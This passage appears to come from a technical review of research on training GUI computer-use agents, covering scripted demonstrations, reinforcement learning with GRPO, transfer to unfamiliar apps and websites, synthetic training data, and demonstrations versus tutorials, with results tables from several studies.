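In Ten-Choice, ten identical icons each hide a message that appears when the pointer is over them, and the agent has to click the one with the requested message. The egocentric version again has a moving view with a hidden gain. In Rotation, the agent turns part of a picture until it lines up with the rest, as in some CAPTCHAs. The agent has to discover how strongly the picture responds and in which direction. One version responds to horizontal movement and the other to movement around an outer ring. Only the first release of the mouse button counts.

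### How scripts produced 24,000 demonstrations

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 900 test episodes (0.1%), so Lu and colleagues needed demonstrations from another source. They wrote scripts rather than use a stronger agent, since GPT-6 Astra completed only 2% of the egocentric Drag episodes.

A script takes one small action at a time and records a screenshot after each. In Ten-Choice, it reads the message that appears and moves on if it is the wrong one. In the tasks with a hidden gain, it estimates the response by comparing its last movement with the effect, then uses the estimate to choose the next movement. The team kept 4,000 successful trajectories for each task, 24,000 in total, which gave 154,713 training examples. A teacher model added a sentence or two of reasoning to each action but did not choose the actions.

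The strategy of trying a control and adjusting therefore came from the people who wrote the scripts. Writing such scripts is useful when no available agent can complete a developer's target tasks, but only if the developer already knows a strategy that works and can express it in code.

The team also made moving the pointer, pressing the button and releasing it separate actions, and the agent gets a new screenshot after each. In many harnesses, a drag is a single action, so the agent sees the result only after it has released the button.

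After training to imitate the scripts' demonstrations, the model, now called LatentLearner-9B, solved 50.0% of the test episodes. The team then trained three more versions of it with GRPO, one for each pair of tasks. The table gives success rates for each task.

| Model | Drag, ordinary | Drag, egocentric | Ten-Choice, ordinary | Ten-Choice, egocentric | Rotation, inner | Rotation, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
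| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After imitation | 96.0% | 41.3% | 99.3% | 40.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.7% | 92.0% | 100.0% | 75.3% | 27.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 16.7% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled success on both egocentric Drag and the inner version of Rotation. But Rotation stayed difficult. Success reached only 27.3% on the inner version and did not change on the outer one, where it stayed at 11.3% even after training on the outer ring alone. The starting rates may be part of the reason. GRPO compared five attempts at each episode. If all episodes were equally hard, a 41% success rate would produce both a success and a failure in about 92% of groups, while an 11% rate would produce no success in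 more than half of them. Many groups would still be useful at the lower rate, so the starting rates cannot be the whole explanation.

GPT-6 Astra did much better on Rotation than the trained model, although some of its failures were avoidable. In some attempts, it lined up the picture but kept moving before letting go.

### Signs that the agent learned to adjust

Lu and colleagues tested whether the agent was compensating for the gain in egocentric Drag. For each movement of a held shape, they divided the distance the agent moved the mouse towards the target by the distance the shape still had to go. The ideal ratio is 1 ÷ gain, which is 1.67 for a gain of 0.6 and 0.8 for a gain of 1.25. An agent that always moved the mouse by the remaining distance would have a ratio of 1 whatever the gain.

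The correlation between the agent's ratio and the ideal one was 0.610 after imitation and 0.803 after reinforcement learning. Since the gain is invisible at the start, the agent must have been responding to how the screen reacted. The result does not show how precisely it did so, because the gains come from two separate ranges and the agent could treat each episode as either sluggish or fast, with one fixed adjustment for each. If the gains are spread evenly within the two ranges, that rule would give a correlation of about 0.94.

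Better adjustment also explains only part of the improvement. After imitation, there were 70 episodes out of 150 in which the agent never moved a held shape, and it failed all 70. It succeeded in 62 of the other 80, or 78%. After reinforcement learning, it moved the shape in 145 episodes and succeeded in 138 of those, or 95%. Most of the gain therefore came from getting hold of the shape more often. In the egocentric version, this requires steering the view until the shape is under the pointer. Getting hold of the shape may therefore depend on the same strategy, but the correlation does not measure this.

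In one pair of attempts, the agent saw identical first screenshots in the two versions of Drag and made the same first move towards a blue rectangle. In the ordinary version, the pointer landed on the rectangle and the agent pressed the button. In the egocentric version, the rectangle was still off centre, so the agent made a second move before pressing. The researchers picked this pair because both attempts succeeded, so it illustrates the strategy but doesn't show how often the agent uses it.

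A separate experiment gives better evidence that a model can go beyond its demonstrations. The team trained another version on demonstrations with only one movement before each press, click or release. For the ordinary Ten-Choice task, all 4,000 demonstrations moved straight to the right icon and clicked it. In testing, this model often landed on a wrong icon, read the message and moved to another. It succeeded in 61 of 150 episodes, and in 46 of those it made between two and ten movements. The other 15 are about as many as random first guesses would get right, since one icon in ten is correct.

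No demonstration showed the model how to search, so it either learned this from the examples of matching messages or could already search before training. General models can search this way, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both solved every ordinary Ten-Choice episode. The habit did not carry over to the egocentric version, where the model trained on single movements succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

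### Other explanations for the improvement

The untrained model's score of 0.1% probably understates its ability. It had to write its reasoning and action in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text), in a format the team had devised. A model that reasons at length would run out of tokens before it reached the action. During reinforcement learning, the team allowed 384 tokens per turn. The untrained model's results on ordinary Drag also suggest a problem with the format or token limit. That task has no hidden information, yet the model solved only one episode in 150, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an older and smaller agent using its own format, solved 34%. Running the untrained model with a higher limit and counting its unreadable responses would show how much of the failure was due to format.

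Comparison with the model trained on single movements gives a better estimate of what the demonstrated strategy added than the rise from 0.1%, because that model had learned the format and practised the same tasks. It solved 27.6% of all episodes, compared with 50.0% for the model whose demonstrations showed repeated adjustment. On egocentric Drag, the two scored 12.0% and 41.3%.

The separate actions were also necessary. When the team went back to making each click or drag a single action and converted the demonstrations to match, overall success was 19.6%. The model still solved every ordinary Drag episode, but it solved only 2% of episodes in each version of Ten-Choice because it never saw a message before it had clicked.

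The tests also closely resemble the training. The model had practised all six tasks, and the gains in egocentric Drag and Ten-Choice came from the same ranges as in training. Half of the Drag episodes use shapes that the model had not seen, Ten-Choice uses new messages and Rotation uses new pictures, so on the scale above this is transfer to new instances. Training a model on Drag and testing it on Rotation would better test whether it had learned a general habit of trying a control and adjusting, but the team did not report such a test.

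The separate actions were also tested on ordinary clicking tasks, with another model trained on clicking data. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a version that clicked in one step. The small difference suggests that separating the actions does no harm in normal software, but this model had not practised with hidden gains, so the result is not evidence that the strategy carries over.

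An agent may also have a strategy but not use it. Lu and colleagues added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions, one telling it to explore before attempting the task and the other that the environment was egocentric. On the same 50 episodes of each task, its success rate rose from 56% to 82% on egocentric Ten-Choice and from 2% to 22% on egocentric Drag. Some of its failures therefore came from not recognising that it needed to explore. Training may similarly lead a small model to use by default an ability it already has. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning does more than that.

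The prompt did not replace practice on Drag, where the trained nine-billion-parameter model reached 92%. However, the two agents worked under different conditions, since GPT-6 Astra issued its mouse actions through code and could carry out several in one turn. It is also unclear whether the advice to explore or the description of the environment helped more, because the team added both sentences at the same time.

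### Studies of wider transfer

Other researchers have tested agents on tasks that differ more from their training. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes agents that trained on randomly generated screens and were then tested on other routes through those screens and on real phone apps. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) tested a web agent only on sites it had not visited in training. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in synthetic copies of four websites and tested it on the live ones. *SoftwareGym* (2026) describes a similar experiment with desktop programs.

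| Study | What was new in the test | Success before → after | Did the base model fail everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Routes through synthetic screens | Base not reported → 17.5% | Unknown, but three general models scored below 2% |
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Real phone apps | 10.3% → 15.5% | No, it failed about nine tasks in ten |
| Gu and colleagues | Instances | 23.0% → 49.1% | Only on tasks that ask for information |
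| Gu and colleagues | Templates | Gain of 15.7 points | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Applications | Gain of 8.3 points | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Websites | 26.2% → 42.9% | No, it failed about three in four |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Live sites instead of copies | 73.4% → 83.4% | No, it failed about one in four |
| *SoftwareGym* | Real desktop programs instead of synthetic ones | 41.4% → 57.0% (pass@3) | No |

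None of the tests on unfamiliar apps, sites or real software began with an agent that failed every task. SEAgent's agent did improve from a success rate of zero on the mapping program GrassGIS, but it had practised in that program. WildAWM's agents improved on all eight outside benchmarks, though they could type commands as well as use the screen.

### New phone tasks and new apps

Gu and colleagues show most clearly how gains shrink as test tasks differ more from the training tasks. They trained UI-TARS-7B, which had already learned from demonstrations, with GRPO and AndroidWorld's checking programs. For each level of transfer, they split the tasks so that the training and test sets had about the same average difficulty. After 500 updates, success rates had risen by 21.8 percentage points on new instances, 15.7 on new templates and 8.3 on new apps. Scores on the training tasks kept rising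 after those on new templates and apps had levelled off, which suggests that much of the later learning was specific to the training tasks. The 49.1% figure for new instances comes from a longer run that began with easy tasks.

The test on new apps is small, with 48 instances from 16 templates in five apps, and half of the templates belong to the recipe app Broccoli. A gain of 8.3 points is four more successes out of 48. A different reinforcement learning algorithm produced the same gains on new templates and new apps, so the drop does not seem to be specific to GRPO.

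One group of tasks did start with no successes. These tasks ask for information, such as the first calendar event after a certain time, and the agent must reply through a special "answer" action. The researchers had only just added this action to the agent's instructions, so the agent may have failed more because of the action format than because it couldn't read a calendar. With training, the agent improved on the easy and medium tasks in this group but still completed none of the hard ones.

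To see what had carried over, the researchers looked at five new templates that the agent failed before training and solved afterwards. In one, it had to delete several named recipes. During training, it had learned to shorten the list with the search box when deleting recipes that contained a given ingredient, and it did the same for the named recipes. In another, it had to answer a different question about the schedule, and its practice in moving through the calendar to a given date helped.

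Using search to narrow a long list is a general interaction strategy, since it works in almost any program with a search box. But these examples come from the test on new templates, so the agent already knew the apps. The researchers also chose the examples after seeing which tasks had improved, and they did not test whether the agent would still succeed without the practice that supposedly taught it the skill.

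A little practice in a new app could help more than the original training had. The researchers gave the agent eight practice instances for each of the five new apps and trained it for 50 more updates. Training a separate version for each app raised success by a further 10.4 points, 6.3 points more than training one version in all five. The practice instances came from the same templates as the test, so this gain shows how quickly the agent can learn particular tasks in a new app, not how well its strategies carry over to other tasks there.

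### Random screens

The screens in *GUI Exploration Lab* are designed to make ordinary knowledge of software useless. Each screen shows a few icons with unusual pictures and random names, and clicking one opens another screen. The screens form a tree up to seven levels deep, with icons for going back and for returning to the home screen. Each task specifies a starting screen and a target screen.

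The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by imitation and then with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewards each click that matches a recorded route. The other lets the agent choose its own route and rewards it only for reaching the right screen, so it can try an icon, go back and try another. They tested the agent on 2,162 tasks in a branch of the tree whose routes were not in the training data.

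| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in five | Seven-click routes solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.3% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| Rewards for single clicks | 17.2% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Rewards for reaching the screen | 17.5% | 25.2% | 8.3% |

The two kinds of reinforcement learning did about equally well on the first attempt. Letting the agent find its own route helped most on the longest routes and when the agent had several attempts, where a habit of trying alternatives should matter most. The paper also shows an attempt in which the agent took a wrong turn, went back and eventually reached the right screen.

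The agent had already seen where each icon in the test branch led, because the imitation data included every link between two screens in the tree. It only had to combine known links into a new route, rather than explore an unfamiliar program.

Other tests suggest that the agent relied heavily on remembered details. It succeeded on 52% of routes in the test branch. Moving the icons to new positions reduced that to 21%, although every icon still led to the same screen, and changing the pictures or names reduced it to about 7%. These tests compare the agent's actions with a recorded route, so they may underestimate how well it would do if it could explore and recover from mistakes.

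The evidence from real apps is positive but slight. The researchers trained each version further on the same 24,000 examples from real software and tested it on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks. The version that had learned to find its own way on random screens solved 18 tasks (15.5%), while a version with no practice on random screens solved 14 (12.1%).

### Unfamiliar websites

Bai and colleagues trained on a much larger scale, using about 292,000 tasks on 127,645 real websites. GPT-4o listed the facts that each task required and made easier tasks by leaving out some of those facts. Each of the 1,167 test tasks comes from a different website, and none of these websites appear in training. The agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned only from those of its own attempts that GPT-4o judged successful. It started with a success rate of 26.2%, so it had many successful attempts to learn from.

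Two of the changes in the agent's behaviour look like interaction strategies. Before training, the agent often repeated an action that had no effect on the screen. Reinforcement learning made this much less common even before the researchers addressed it directly. They then removed from the training data any step that left the screen looking the same, even from successful attempts. The supplement to *WebGym* reports that this raised the peak success rate from 33.0% to 34.5%. Noticing that a click has done nothing and trying something else is useful on any website.

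The agent also learned to keep notes. It sees only recent screenshots, so when it compares two products, it may no longer see the first price. To compensate, it writes an updated memory at each step. This did not help the agent before training, when it scored 26.2% with the memory and 27.4% without it. After training, it scored 34.5% with the memory and 31.5% without it, so practice seems to have taught it what to write down.

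Variety in the practice tasks also mattered. Removing half of the subject areas lowered the peak from 34.5% to 31.0%. The agent still had about 150,000 tasks available and made only 36,000 attempts, so it was not just repeating the same tasks. Training on easy tasks alone gave 36.9%, better than a mixture weighted towards harder ones. The easy tasks covered many more websites than the harder ones, which were concentrated on a small number. This is encouraging for developers of weak agents, who may have to begin with easy tasks anyway. Most of these results come from single training runs, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

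The largest improvement, from 38.2% to 42.9%, came from allowing a third fewer steps per attempt in training. Bai and colleagues suggest that this favours direct attempts over ones that take unnecessary steps before succeeding. An agent that almost never succeeds might need a longer limit instead, because a shorter one could cut off its few successful attempts before they finish.

### Synthetic copies of real software

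Awadallah and colleagues wanted to train web agents on tasks that are unsafe or impossible to practise on live sites, such as sending email from a real account. They recorded people using a site and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote a working copy of the site with its own database. People reviewed the copy and the coding agent improved it, usually over three to five rounds.

To test how well practice in such copies carries over, the team copied four public websites and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the successful trajectories of a GPT-5.4-based agent in the copies. They trained the comparison model on a little data from other sites, so that it could at least work in the same harness. Both trained models then attempted tasks on the live sites.

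| Website | Without the copies | With the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

Success rose on all four sites despite differences in layout, advertising and loading times. This is good evidence that skills learned in synthetic software carry over to real software. It is weaker evidence that strategies carry over, because the synthetic copies reproduce the main features of the test sites. The model may have learned where GitHub keeps its settings, for example, which would not help it on another site. It also had more training data than the comparison model, and the experiment had no model trained on the same amount of extra data from unrelated sites.

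The team's earlier agent, Fara-7B, had learned only from public websites. It solved 18.8% of the tasks in six synthetic applications, including email and a calendar, while the new nine-billion-parameter agent, which had practised in those applications, solved 71.8%. The gap suggests that web skills carry over badly, though some of Fara-7B's failures may reflect caution that the team had deliberately trained into it. They had trained it to stop before any irreversible action, such as sending a message, and some of the tasks end with such an action.

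The programs in *SoftwareGym* are more varied, with 182 synthetic desktop applications in twelve categories. Training an agent on trajectories from them raised its pass@3 on OSWorld from 41.4% to 57.0%, without any training data from OSWorld's own applications. This is a better test of general skill than practising in a copy of the target program, but the agent could already solve 41% of the tasks within three attempts before this training, so it already had many of the skills it needed.

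## What practice on generated tasks can and cannot replace

A developer whose agent fails every target task can instead ask someone who knows the software to do a task once and record it. The recording is expensive, but it provides several things, and practice on generated tasks replaces some of them much better than others.

### What a demonstration supplies

Suppose an accountant records herself doing the budget task. She enters the total of column B in B14, leaving out two rows that hold only estimates, then presses Ctrl+S and keeps the Excel format when the dialog appears. The table breaks down what an agent could get from her recording.

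| What the recording supplies | In the budget task | Can practice supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the task can be done | The saved file contains the right total | Only once some attempt or script succeeds |
| The order of steps | The formula comes before the save | Often, if the agent can already do most steps |
| Facts about the software | Saving opens a dialog, and one button keeps the format | Sometimes, if the agent comes across them |
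| What the user counts as a good result | Estimates do not belong in the total | No, unless the instruction or the verifier includes it |

Proof that a task can be done matters because repeated failure looks the same whether the task is hard or impossible. ScienceBoard, a test on scientific programs, includes 26 tasks in the proof-checking language Lean. *AutoGUIWorld* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) excluded all 26 from its tests because an audit had found faults in 13 of them. Nine require proving a false statement. An agent could practise on those nine forever without succeeding, while a person trying to record a demonstration would probably have noticed the problem within a day.

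Practice is better for learning the order of steps. An agent that can already open files, type formulas and save them may learn to combine these actions by trial and error, using a reward for the final result to identify an order that works.

Facts about the software are harder to learn through practice. In one example from *UI-Mate*, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires in a game made with the Godot game engine. It chose the right bullet file but attached it to the copy of the character in the current level instead of the reusable template behind all the copies. The two operations look almost identical on the screen, so the agent treated the task as finished. A reliable verifier would have marked the attempt as failed, but that wouldn't have shown the agent that templates exist.

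Practice cannot reveal what a particular user wants if the instruction leaves it out. *UI-Mate* points out that office routines depend on people's own templates, naming conventions and file organisation, which they rarely spell out. Two accountants could give the same instruction about the same budget file and want different totals. When a model writes the practice task and its checking program, the agent learns to meet the standard set there, which may differ from the user's.

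### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Some researchers argue that practice can't even supply the order of steps to an agent that never succeeds, because reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses that the model itself produces.
2. It makes the successful responses more probable, but it does not write new ones.
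3. A model that never succeeds at a task produces no successful response to that task.
4. Practice on other tasks also only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do.
5. So reinforcement learning cannot rescue a model that never succeeds, and somebody else has to supply the first success.

The first three premises follow from how GRPO works when it has only the model's own attempts and a reward for complete success, and the dispute is about the fourth.

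In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, varying the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and generally solved more of the problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Training had apparently concentrated the models on a few routes to an answer and made other routes rarer, including some that worked. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, however, did let a model solve problems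 that had been out of its reach.

If GUI agents behave the same way, practice could raise a 5% success rate to 50%, but an agent that starts at zero would need a teacher.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that such experiments stopped too early and relied on subjects like mathematics, on which the base models had already been trained heavily. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems, including programming, science questions and logic puzzles. They penalized the model for drifting from a reference version, and periodically replaced that reference with a newer one so that learning did not stall. The trained model succeeded nearly every time on some puzzles that the base model had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. But on some mathematics tests,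 the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues would predict.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a defender of the fourth premise can always say that the base model would have succeeded eventually. That makes the premise impossible to refute and not very useful. For a developer who pays for every virtual machine run, an agent that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts can't do the task, and training that raises its success rate to 50% adds an ability.

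On that practical reading, the fourth premise is false as a general rule. Sun and colleagues' model went from no successes to solving most of DELTA's puzzles, and Prakash and Buvanesh's model did the same on problems with large graphs. But both models had everything they needed to build a solution, since they could write any program or follow any link. The argument is much stronger when the agent lacks a fact, such as the menu command it never tries in the ten-step example.

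### MAG: more tasks solved, and 137 still unsolved

There is little evidence from GUI agents on this dispute. The most direct comes from *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test on copies of six websites. The agent gets a screenshot with numbered boxes around the controls and a list of what the boxes contain. At each step, it chooses an action and writes a sentence telling a human user what to do. It has 25 steps for each task.

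The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 14 of the 174 test tasks (8.0%), and the harness could execute only 19% of its responses. The researchers first trained it to imitate correct demonstrations of 396 other tasks. This taught it the response format, and the harness could then execute about 98% of its responses. But the agent solved only 12 test tasks (6.9%), partly because it had also learned to declare itself finished too early.

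The team then tried ten versions of ordinary GRPO, varying the rewards and the order of the tasks. None produced a lasting gain. On most tasks, every attempt in the group failed.

Training worked when the team added successful attempts by GPT-5.5 to the groups. GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 407 training tasks twice and solved 139 at least once. For each of those 139 tasks, the team combined six attempts by the small agent with one or two successful ones by GPT-5.5. They used the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. If the agent fails all six attempts and GPT-5.5 supplies two successes, the average reward is 2/8, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

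After ten rounds, the agent solved 23 of the 174 tasks (13.2%). It gained 17 tasks and lost six. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The researchers also gave each version six attempts at every task:

| | After imitation | After GRPO with GPT-5.5's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over the six attempts | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Solved at least once in six (pass@6) | 14.4% | 21.3% |
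| Tasks never solved | 149 | 137 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that the agent gained new ability, because pass@6 would have stayed flat if training had only made existing abilities more reliable. That inference is too strong. An agent that succeeds at a task 2% of the time will solve it at least once in six attempts about 11% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 20%, that figure becomes 74%, although the agent could already do the task. Six failures are also weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. Yue and colleagues found their reversals with far more attempts, and nobody has reported what happens to these agents after hundreds of attempts.

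Even if the ability is new, it did not come from practice alone, because GPT-5.5 supplied successes that the agent had not produced. *MAG* is therefore better evidence for the value of demonstrations than against it. The main comparison does not include an agent that only imitated GPT-5.5's successes, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

The agent's gains were also limited to test tasks that resembled its training tasks. Of the 174 test tasks, 159 share a template with a training task. On the other 15, the agent solved one before GRPO and one after, while GPT-5.5 solved seven using screen coordinates. The agent made no net gain on long tasks either. Of the 52 test tasks whose recorded solution takes more than eight steps, it solved one before GRPO and one after, while GPT-5.5 solved 17 using the same numbered boxes as the agent. When the small agent had to give coordinates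 instead of box numbers, the same training raised its score only from 7.5% to 8.0%.

### Synthetic data against human recordings

If an agent does need demonstrations, they can come from models instead of people. *AutoGUIWorld* describes a way to produce them without running any software. An image generator draws a desktop, and a model writes a task that fits the picture. A planner then lists the actions and what each should change on the screen. For each action, the image generator edits the current screenshot to show the result. If the action opens a menu, the generator has to draw the menu and leave the document behind it unchanged. Another model finds the coordinates of each action's target.

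The team made 79,266 training examples this way and used them to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained a second copy on about 350,000 examples from AgentNet, the collection of human recordings. The synthetic data did better on all four tests of real software, which covered Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and scientific programs. The gap was largest on ScienceBoard without its Lean tasks:

| Training data | ScienceBoard tasks solved, out of 143 | Success rate |
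|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20 | 14.0% |
| AgentNet, best checkpoint | 24 | 16.8% |
| *AutoGUIWorld* | 46 | 32.2% |

Half of the gain over the base model came from KAlgebra, a mathematics program, where the agent went from solving 2 of the 31 tasks to solving 15. Success on Chrome tasks fell in both the Ubuntu and Windows tests, even though Chrome made up the largest part of the training data.

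The two agents differed in more than their training data. Only the agent trained on AgentNet reasoned before each action, and the team did not match the amount of computation. The synthetic-data run made three passes over its data, while the AgentNet run appears to have made about one, judging by its number of updates and assuming the same batch size. The pipeline can also build scenes around tasks from a benchmark, which would bring practice closer to the tests if the team used that option for its training data.

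Synthetic screenshots do not replace everything in a recording. Since no program ran, a successful trajectory does not prove that the task can be done. A model judge found that about 3% of the desktop screenshots did not match the action before them, for example because the generator had invented some text. Nearly all the trajectories also end in success, so they offer little practice in dealing with obstacles. The planner and the image generator supplied the order of steps and the facts about each program, which they had learned from other data. The method therefore suits software that these models already know something about, and is less promising for a company's private program.

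Jung and colleagues found that UI-TARS 7B's OSWorld score fell from 26.3% to 10% or less after the model was trained to imitate the human recordings in AgentNet. The difference in training length and three other details make it hard to blame the recordings alone, although the drop looks like stronger evidence against them.

Training on the team's synthetic data, which came from Kimi-K2.5, also lowered the agent's score before raising it, with the first checkpoint scoring only 11.7%. Some of the drop may come from switching the agent to a new format. But the score from training on AgentNet had levelled off by the end of that shorter run, which suggests that more training on AgentNet would not have helped.

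The synthetic tasks were also closer to the test tasks. Nearly half of the labelled trajectories use LibreOffice and another fifth use several applications, and both kinds of task are common in OSWorld. How the team balanced the synthetic data also affected the results. After about 700 updates, an agent trained on data balanced by combination of applications scored 30.9%, while one trained on data balanced by type of action scored 24.9%, which was below its starting score.

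The pipeline replaced human clicking, but it still relied on human-made examples of tasks and documents. Each time Kimi-K2.5 invented a task, it received an instruction from AgentNet as an example of style. The practice desktops contained 912 real spreadsheets from online forums and thousands of presentations that researchers had published.

The two studies also had different results on whether training on AgentNet does harm. It cut UI-TARS's score by more than half but slightly raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on ScienceBoard. Training on human recordings therefore isn't always harmful, and the harm seems to depend on the model, the format or the test. In both studies, people had recorded whatever tasks the collectors asked for, and neither study tested how much a recording of the target task would help.

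### Training on the test tasks themselves

*SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that question, aiming to prepare small agents for the five main websites in WebArena without using the test tasks. GPT-4.1 grouped the controls on each page by function, tried a few from each group, and proposed tasks based on what happened. It then attempted the tasks, changing any that mentioned something the site did not have. Afterwards it removed steps that did not contribute to the final version of the task. This produced up to 500 demonstrations for each site.

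For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4.1 attempt the test tasks and trained the agents on those attempts. They also rebuilt two earlier methods for generating data, OS-Genesis and Explorer, with the same model.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1's attempts at the test tasks | 16.4% | 23.5% |
| SynthAgent's tasks | 20.8% | 17.3% |
| OS-Genesis's tasks | 13.3% | 14.6% |
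| Explorer's tasks | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Wang and colleagues treat training on the test tasks as an upper bound, but Qwen did better when trained on the synthetic ones. One reason may be the quality of the demonstrations, which came from GPT-4.1. It solves only 25.2% of the test tasks, so unless the team filtered its attempts, about three quarters of the demonstrations on those tasks failed. The test set was also much smaller. The reported percentages are consistent with 226 tasks, compared with up to 2,500 synthetic ones.

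UI-TARS had the opposite result. After training on the test tasks, it came within two points of its teacher, as would be expected if it had memorised GPT-4.1's routes. The differences are ten tasks in one direction and 14 in the other, which is too few to support a general ranking. But they suggest that a few hundred well-made synthetic tasks per site can help as much as unreliable demonstrations of the test tasks themselves.

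Training on Explorer's data roughly halved both agents' scores, which shows that synthetic data can make an agent worse. Explorer keeps changing the task while the model is working on it, and 68% of its trajectories ran out of steps before finishing anything. An agent that imitates these trajectories learns to keep acting without completing a task.

### Demonstrations of tasks that the agent had failed

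*UI-Mate* measured how much a good demonstration helps when it shows the exact task the agent has to do. The team picked 30 OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate-27B had failed but a stronger agent could solve. They turned each demonstration into a written plan and gave it to the agent during the attempt, without training on the demonstrations.

The plan divides the task into parts, each with a goal, a way to tell when it is complete, and a description of the actions. It contains no screen coordinates, so the agent still has to find each control. It also leaves out answers such as the values to enter. The agent sees only the current part's details and a checklist of the other parts.

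With the demonstration, the average score over five runs per task rose from 40.3% to 65.8%. The agent improved on 18 tasks, did worse on four and stayed the same on eight. On four tasks, it scored zero without the demonstration and got a perfect score in every run with it. Since the model's weights were the same in both conditions, the agent must already have been able to carry out every step of those four tasks, but lacked the right order or a fact that the plan contained.

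The team chose the 30 tasks because the agent had failed them, yet the agent averaged 40.3% on them without any help. Many of the original failures were evidently bad luck or partial successes, and more attempts would have been enough to get a first success. Only the tasks that stayed at zero resemble the problem of starting with no successes, and even on those, five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%.

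A second experiment used 33 long office tasks from OSWorkerBench, with a stronger agent's successful attempts as demonstrations. The rate of complete success rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. The average attempt grew from 173 steps to 216, because without a plan the agent often stopped after doing only part of the work. Here the demonstration showed the agent how much the user expected, which it had failed to infer from the instruction.

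These demonstrations supply everything in the accountant's recording at once, so the experiments don't show how much each part helped. They also required a person or a stronger agent to have already done the same task. Far fewer recordings would be needed if each one also helped with related tasks. The team collected 45 human recordings for that purpose but has tried only ten. Those ten gave a net improvement after the team repeated the recorded steps to match the number of items in the new task, but the results were too unstable to report as a main finding.

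### Could exploration have found the same knowledge?

Facts and procedures are easier to get from tutorials, because software makers have already written them. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much tutorials help on all 169 ScienceBoard tasks, and how much an agent can add by exploring. The agents received extra text, and sometimes a picture, before each task, without any change to model weights.

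A model first reads the official tutorials and extracts two kinds of notes. Fact cards explain concepts and settings, such as why orbital data in the astronomy program Celestia go out of date. Procedures list the steps for a particular goal, such as fetching a molecule by its identifier.

Tutorials often skip steps that seem obvious to a human reader, so an agent carries out each procedure in the real program and fills in the missing steps. A model judge then checks whether the result matches the stated goal, and the system keeps only the procedures that pass.

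Next, the agent explores from the procedures that worked. After learning to give a molecule a solid surface in ChimeraX, for example, it may look for a next step, such as making the surface transparent, or an alternative, such as a dotted surface. It may also look for other ways to reach the starting point. Each new procedure has to pass the same check. Over seven rounds, exploration increased the collection from 467 procedures to 997.

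The researchers gave GPT-5.5 different parts of this material and ran each task three times. The average gives the six programs equal weight.

| Material given to GPT-5.5 | Average | KAlgebra | GRASS GIS (maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Fact cards only | 32.4% | 48.4% | 31.4% |
| Fact cards and untested tutorial procedures | 25.9% | 57.0% | 6.9% |
| Fact cards and tested tutorial procedures | 29.9% | 59.1% | 8.8% |
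| All tested procedures, including explored ones, but no fact cards | 41.1% | 64.5% | 42.2% |
| Fact cards and all tested procedures | 48.2% | 80.7% | 49.0% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 29.9% to 48.2% that came from exploration. However, adding the tested tutorial procedures to the fact cards made the average slightly worse than with the cards alone, and in GRASS GIS it cut success from 31.4% to 8.8%. The agent receives at most two procedures for a task. If none of the available procedures fits, one for a similar task may mislead the agent, although the researchers did not test this explanation. Exploration seems to have helped by filling gaps in the set of procedures, so that the agent more often had one that suited the task.

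Exploration can supply much of what a demonstration would have, and in GRASS GIS it supplied more than the tutorials did. But every search began with a procedure that a person had written, and the exploring model could consult the tutorials and manuals as it went. The experiment did not include a run in which an agent explored the same programs without these materials. SEAgent's agent improved on GRASS GIS without tutorials, but it was a much smaller model, so comparing the two results can't show how much the tutorials contributed.

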